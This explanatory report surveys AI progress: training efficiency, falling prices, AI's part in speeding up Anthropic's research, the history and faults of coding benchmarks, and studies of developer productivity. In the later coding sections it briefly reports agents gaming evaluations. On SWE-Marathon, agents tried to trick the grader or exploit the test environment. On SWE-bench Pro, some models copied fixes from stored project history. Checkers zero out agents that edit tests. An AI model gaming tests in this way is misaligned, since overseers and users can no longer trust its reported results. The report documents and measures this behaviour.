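Researchers also found ways to train equally good models with less compute. To measure this algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from families of LLaMA models, in which Meta had used the same method at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A new model could therefore match an old one with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute each year.

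The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The central estimates are fivefold and fourfold a year using the first two LLaMA families, but 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. Extra compute seemed to help the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

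By the central estimates, compute and methods contributed about equally. Fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year (0.168 × ln 5), and better methods add 0.30. I would not rely on that split, because both numbers depend on the same uncertain k.

### The falling price of a given score

Buyers can now get last year's AI performance for a small fraction of last year's price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. By their estimates, the cost of DNA sequencing fell one-fourth as fast.

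Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% with an OpenAI model cost 30 cents a question. (They call the model o3, but the release date they give belongs to the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The 75% seems to be corrected for guessing, since Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is what someone would score on average if they knew three quarters of the answers and guessed the rest from four options.

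That is a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months, to about 0.6 cents. It fell faster mainly because the example starts when models had just reached that score. Roodman and Bye found that prices drop by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Six quarters at 66% make a drop of about 650-fold, close to the one in the example. Prices may fall faster early on because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices on this test also fell in bursts, according to Tom's Hardware, so the result depends on which two dates are compared.

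Better chips explain only a small part of the average fall in prices. Epoch AI puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year, which would cut prices by about a third. The remaining fall, nearly ninefold a year, must have other causes. Companies have made smaller models that match older, larger ones, often by training them on the larger models' answers. They have also made the software that runs models more efficient, and they may have cut their profit margins. However, hardware probably contributes more than raw chip performance suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

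Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a 24.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one. Companies also tune their models to well-known tests, and Tom's Hardware notes that prices fell faster on the benchmarks without randomised elements, which are easier to train for, so 13-fold may be somewhat too high for ordinary work. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money and so subsidise their customers. Subsidies could explain part of the drop, but they would have to keep growing extraordinarily fast to sustain a 13-fold yearly fall for long.

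The companies' bills have not fallen as answers have become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### AI's own contribution to AI research

Part of the recent progress comes from AI itself. METR examined internal Anthropic data and interviewed about 15 employees between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

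The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before that (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes that figure as very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Most of that help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, so its assessment is weak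 evidence that AI drove much of the progress before then.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast but did not speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the work overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

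METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't reliably judge whether it did, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish, who had moved from OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

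## How did models go from completing lines of code to finishing software tasks?

In 2021, the standard test of a programming model was whether it could write one short function. Five years later, researchers were asking agents to rebuild whole programs. Models improved enormously in between, but the best-known scores overstate their ability because some tests were faulty and the models had seen some of the answers.

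### Writing one function

GPT-3 could write simple code, though OpenAI hadn't designed it to program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public GitHub projects. They called the models Codex, and a version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot.

To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests, which are short programs, then run the function on known inputs and check its output. Earlier researchers had often scored code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, which works badly because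 two very different programs can do the same job.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on one attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Codex was reliable only on very simple tasks. It had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, a 17% chance for one that added up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for one that undid a simple scrambling of text.

Results like these depend on how many attempts the model gets. Researchers report them as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

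pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 choices contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The shortcut 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

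With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. But someone using autocomplete usually has no tests for a function that doesn't exist yet, and won't read 100 suggestions. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex further on correct functions, and at least one of its 100 attempts passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When they submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure fell to 44.5%.

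HumanEval's tests also missed many mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the same problems, and one-attempt scores fell by up to 23%. Later models came close to perfect scores on HumanEval, but it never measured whether a model could navigate a large program.

### Fixing a bug in a real project

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a test, *SWE-bench*, from work that programmers had already done. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which others review before it becomes part of the project. They kept 2,294 that had fixed a reported problem and had come with tests.

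For each task, the model receives the problem report and the whole codebase as it was before the human fix, and must write a change that solves the problem. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the human fixes average 33. Tests that the model never sees then check its change. Some failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so they show whether the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they show whether the change broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

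The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It couldn't explore the code itself, so a search program picked files and pasted them into its input. In almost half of the tasks, the program picked none of the files that needed changing. This explains only part of the low score, because Claude 2 still solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the right files.

Better software around the model made a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier subset of SWE-bench with an early file-search setup and 28.3% with a more sophisticated system called CodeR. By August 2024, the best agents had reached 20% on the full benchmark.

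Some of the remaining tasks were practically impossible. In one, a user had reported that a function in the scikit-learn project ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the fixed code to display a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

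GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks. Agents also did better on Verified when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty. The often-cited rise in SWE-bench scores from 2% in 2023 to 81% in late 2025 combines results from these two sets of tasks, so part of it comes from the change of benchmark.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified alone still rose very fast. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 62.3%, or 70.2% with custom software around it. The record was 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% by the end of the year.

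### What did the 81% measure?

SWE-bench Verified mostly measured small repairs to well-known projects. Brand and Denain report that the developers who checked the tasks expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes rather than new features. The task descriptions are unusually clear because OpenAI removed the vague ones. Programmers at most companies work on private code that no model was trained on, often from vaguer requests.

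Faulty tests also remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

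The 59.4% fault rate applies only to hard tasks and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 84%, and the record was already 81%.

Some models did have knowledge that the tasks didn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

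To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, then checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is clear evidence of contamination, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it had added to any model's score. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

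### The trouble with SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both the small tasks and the contamination with *SWE-Bench Pro*. Its 1,865 tasks need 107 lines of changes across four files on average. The researchers took public code from projects whose licences should discourage AI companies from training on it, and bought private code from startups.

Scores were much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the public tasks, with 43.6%, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the private ones, with 17.8%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on public tasks and 15.7% on private ones. Models may have scored higher on the public tasks because they had memorised some of the code, but the private projects may also be harder, which is Deng and colleagues' explanation.

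OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Changes in how people ran the test probably account for some of the rise, because the 23.3% is far below the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues report. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending the test after another audit. Human reviewers found 249 of the public tasks broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

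If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed many of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests were too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. In contrast, another task's tests reproduced a bug from the original project, so they would fail any agent that wrote the feature correctly.

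Other models found the answers on the test machine. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the project's stored history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch guards against this on the older benchmark by deleting all history after the date of the problem report and cutting the agent off from the internet.

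### Would anyone merge the code?

Passing even a perfect set of tests wouldn't show that a change is good enough to use, because a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also care whether other people can read and extend the code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

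The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of those, so METR scaled its results to account for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for instance, METR counted that as 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' overall scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

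Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, problems a programmer could often correct quickly. In others, the fix didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it.

METR doesn't regard this as a hard limit on the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. Even so, an agent that scored 60% would have handled far fewer than 60% of a company's bug reports unaided. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

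### Progress on code the models hadn't seen

The faults in these benchmarks mostly affect how good the models seem at any one time, and they can't account for the improvement. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 3.6% of Pro's private tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, solved 17.8% of the same tasks. The code probably wasn't in either model's training data. METR's time horizons, which are based on different tasks, also rose steeply over that period.

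Newer tests give stronger evidence. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks from 91 projects, so their solutions can't be in a model's training data, although the model may have been trained on code from those projects. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks.

In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreate entire existing programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both recreated gotree, a program for handling evolutionary trees, in several programming languages for $100 to $400. Models fully recreated 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs and came within 1% on four more. They did worst on ruff, which checks and tidies Python code. Models may have seen the original programs in training, but rewriting one in another language takes more than copying it. The task also suits agents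 unusually well because the original program defines exactly what the new one should do.

Agents did much worse when the standard was higher or the work was longer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 private tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. An agent's work scores zero if it has any fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it, and otherwise earns points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 led with an average score of 51.8% on all 150 tasks, but averaged only 13.4% on the hardest 50.

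In one task, the agent had to write a function for displaying warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to the screen. Users would have noticed no difference, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these longer warnings would go there. This code would pass ordinary tests, but it scores zero on FrontierCode. FrontierCode's maker, Cognition, sells coding agents and uses another model to grade some of the quality rules, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the gap between working code and acceptable code is consistent with METR's findings.

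*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents' endurance with 20 very long tasks. Attempts used an average of 27 million tokens, and the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to trick the grader or exploit the test environment instead of doing the work. A company that leaves an agent unsupervised for hours would need to check for such cheating as well as for honest mistakes.

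### Three generations of tools

Programmers' tools changed along with the tests. The first generation was autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made popular. Autocomplete did some of the typing and saved programmers from looking up routine commands, but they still chose which file to work in, read each suggestion and decided whether to keep it. HumanEval was a good test for this kind of tool because the programmer had already decided which function to write.

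Agents that work beside the developer took over more of the job. A programmer can describe a bug to the agent in Cursor, an editor built around AI, and the agent will search the project, change several files, run the program and respond to the errors. The programmer watches and can correct it at any point. These tools spread widely in 2025, and competition grew. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, companies that sold AI editors began building their own models, and Google released its own editor, Antigravity, that November.

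The third generation of tools can work alone. Copilot now has a cloud agent that investigates a project, writes a plan, changes a separate copy of the code and prepares a pull request, according to Mynavi News' *2026年注目のAIコーディングツールTOP5、総合1位はClaude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex app, which shares its name with the 2021 model, lets a developer run several agents on different jobs at once. Agents now handle most of the steps between the request and the proposed change, but people still decide what to build, describe it clearly enough and judge the result.

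An agent working alone needs to be more reliable, because nobody is there to stop it if it misunderstands something early on. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how engineers at Cognition leave Claude Fable 5 running overnight. An earlier Claude model had finished moving a database but introduced several subtle bugs. Earlier models also tended to settle on the first plausible cause when asked to investigate failures. Anthropic published this customer story to promote its product, so it is better evidence of how people use agents than of how reliable the new model is.

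All three generations are still in use, often within one product. Copilot's basic paid plan includes unlimited autocomplete, while chat and agent work use up credits, according to Quick Online Tips' *8 Best AI Tools for Coding* (2026). An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task, so companies are less willing to offer unlimited use.

### Coding agents in late 2026

By November 2026, an agent could build a small, complete product from a written description. Playtech's *Claude Code, Codex și Google Antigravity, puse la aceeași probă* reports on a journalist who asked three agents for the same browser extension, which had to take and edit screenshots, work offline and request as few permissions as possible. All three produced a working extension, and the journalist chose between them mainly on design. Codex's text was too small, and Antigravity used old-fashioned pop-up boxes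 for typing notes. One project is a very small sample, but a similar test in 2021 would have been about whether any of the code ran.

Progress over the year is harder to measure because testers keep replacing their benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the firm launched its index in May 2026 with a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The firm dropped those tasks and added DeepSWE in June, replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October and moved to a new version of FrontierCode in November. The index now also includes Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 technical jobs that agents do by typing commands, and 124 questions about how existing code works. Scores from May and November therefore can't be compared directly.

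Artificial Analysis now checks successful attempts at FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench for cheating. An agent gets zero if it edited the tests or found a published solution online, though it may read documentation and install ordinary software. Another AI model does much of the checking because a single attempt can involve far more commands than a person would want to read.

Ordinary users have no such checks unless they set them up themselves. An application can appear to work while letting the wrong people log in or read its database. Mynavi News advises developers to review and test AI-written code especially carefully when it handles payments, personal information or company data.

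## Did better coding models lead to more software?

Yes, but the amount of finished software has grown far less than the amount of code. Developers who adopted the main kinds of AI tool saved nearly three times as many code changes as before, yet published only about 30% more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that put developers' adoption of AI coding tools at 90% in 2025, and a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI daily. High adoption doesn't prove that the tools help, because some employers require them. Coinbase, for instance, dismissed engineers who did not adopt them.

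### What the randomized trials found

The largest trials tested autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave GitHub Copilot to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it.

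Counting output can overstate productivity gains, because a developer with an AI tool might split the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this in its 2025 trial by having developers list their tasks before a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

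Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew a lot about them that nobody had written down. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

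The 19% figure applies to experts working on familiar, complicated code with the models of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is probably the more lasting result, because it casts doubt on every survey in which people estimate their own gains.

METR tried to update the result with newer tools from August 2025 and published the outcome in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

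METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks, and they were probably the people who gained most from it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

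Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts each by 10%. A ninth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer keeps the ninth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. AI cut the time tasks took by about 6% overall, but by 12% on those where developers had expected it to help a lot. The gains were probably even larger on the tasks that developers held back from the experiment.

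METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, struggled to say how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

People report much larger gains in surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their teams, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard their project doesn't really need. METR's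 staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### From code to releases

None of these trials followed the work through to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did so for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It combined public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot, and covered all three generations of tools.

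The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. A comparison with non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, since many of them were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how much each developer's output changed from that developer's earlier average. The table shows the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

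| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +25% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | about +30% |

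The last column adds up effects measured on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The release figure also leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, which is still nearly five times the rise in releases.

The percentages are averages across developers, and they overstate the growth in total output because less active developers gained more in percentage terms. Agents working beside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%.

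Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to increase their output. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had a short burst of activity but no lasting gain. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, ended up with 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109% rise for agents, but not most of it.

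The release figure is the least certain in the table. Because releases are rare, it covers only the minority of developers who had published one in the weeks before they adopted the tool. It also varied by product, from 29% for Claude Code users to almost zero for users of OpenAI's Codex. Still, the gains shrank similarly from stage to stage for developers with different activity levels.

More new software became available to the public through app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

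Demirer and colleagues then added up the downloads (or ratings, for Apple) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores where they could measure use. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, but good apps could also go unnoticed because people's attention and the space in search results don't grow with the number of apps. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also included only about a year of data on agents, and a successful app can take longer than that to gain users.

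The study's biggest gap is unpublished software. It covers public GitHub projects and app stores, so it misses most of the programs that companies write for themselves. A tool that saves one accounting department an hour a day would be valuable, but it would have no downloads to count.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. At each stage of production, people have to add their own effort to the previous stage's output. For example, they have to review a pull request before merging it and decide whether a product is ready to release.

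How much of a gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25, which gives this formula for output:

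Y = (aX⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is AI-assisted work, H is human effort, and a is the weight on X. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. For example, if a = 0.5 and X and H both start at 1, Y also starts at 1.

If AI triples X, then X⁻³ falls to 1/27. The sum in brackets falls from 1 to 0.519, and output rises to 1.24, a gain of 24%. If X becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero, the sum is 0.5, and output is 1.26. Going from three times as much code to an infinite amount therefore adds only two percentage points to the gain. By contrast, if X triples and human effort also becomes 30% more productive, output rises to 1.60.

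The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. Unlimited X would double output if the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.25, and would multiply output by eight if it were 0.75.

For autocomplete, the researchers got the best fit with the weight a at about 0.75. They applied the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, using each step's output as the next step's X. Starting from 228% more lines, the formula predicts gains of about 55%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The match is good, but the researchers chose the two parameters to fit those same five numbers, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

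Agents are a better test because the researchers didn't use them to set the parameters. If agents only helped with writing code, then under the formula they could increase the number of files by at most 59%, however many lines they wrote. The measured gain for agents working beside the developer was 187%. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

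The 26% limit would therefore rise if AI took over more of the reviewing, testing and releasing, or wrote code that needed less checking. It would also rise if people moved to the slow stages. The limit assumes that human effort stays fixed, but a developer who used to spend half the day writing code could spend that time on the other stages. If human effort (H) doubled and X were unlimited, output would be 2.52 times the original level. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer similarly suggests smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

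### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a company that sold software to other businesses and put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

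It reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Factors other than AI may have caused some of that rise, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed. By this measure, AI increased output by about 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

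The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review was the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, and it handled the difference mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

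Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first started using AI, then kept growing for months. Developers may have been learning to use the tools, but the tools were also improving, and Demirer and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested for a jump after an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as those after the real releases. They still lean towards better models as the cause, because the gains of Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

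### Who gains most

Studies disagree about whether beginners or experts benefit more. Cui and colleagues found larger gains from autocomplete among less experienced developers. According to He and colleagues, Daniotti and colleagues found in a 2026 *Science* paper that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were similar across engineering ranks, and the largest percentage rise was among managers, many of whom had written little code before.

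The type of work may explain some of the disagreement. Autocomplete helps most with routine code, which experts already know well, while agents produce large amounts of code that somebody has to judge, and experienced developers are better at judging it. The age of the code matters too. AI raised the company's output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down on projects that were ten years old on average.

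### The quality of the extra code

Two measures from the company with the doubling target are evidence against a sudden drop in quality as pull requests increased. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, and code can become harder to maintain without anyone undoing it. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall, and the data don't show whether those bugs were old or came from the new code.

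Other evidence is less reassuring. An earlier study by He and others found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster in the short term but ended up with more complex code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. In that data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. Faros has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such problems, and its figures don't establish that AI caused them.

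*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. The paper found no extra rounds at the researchers' own company, though AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble with it than with other code.

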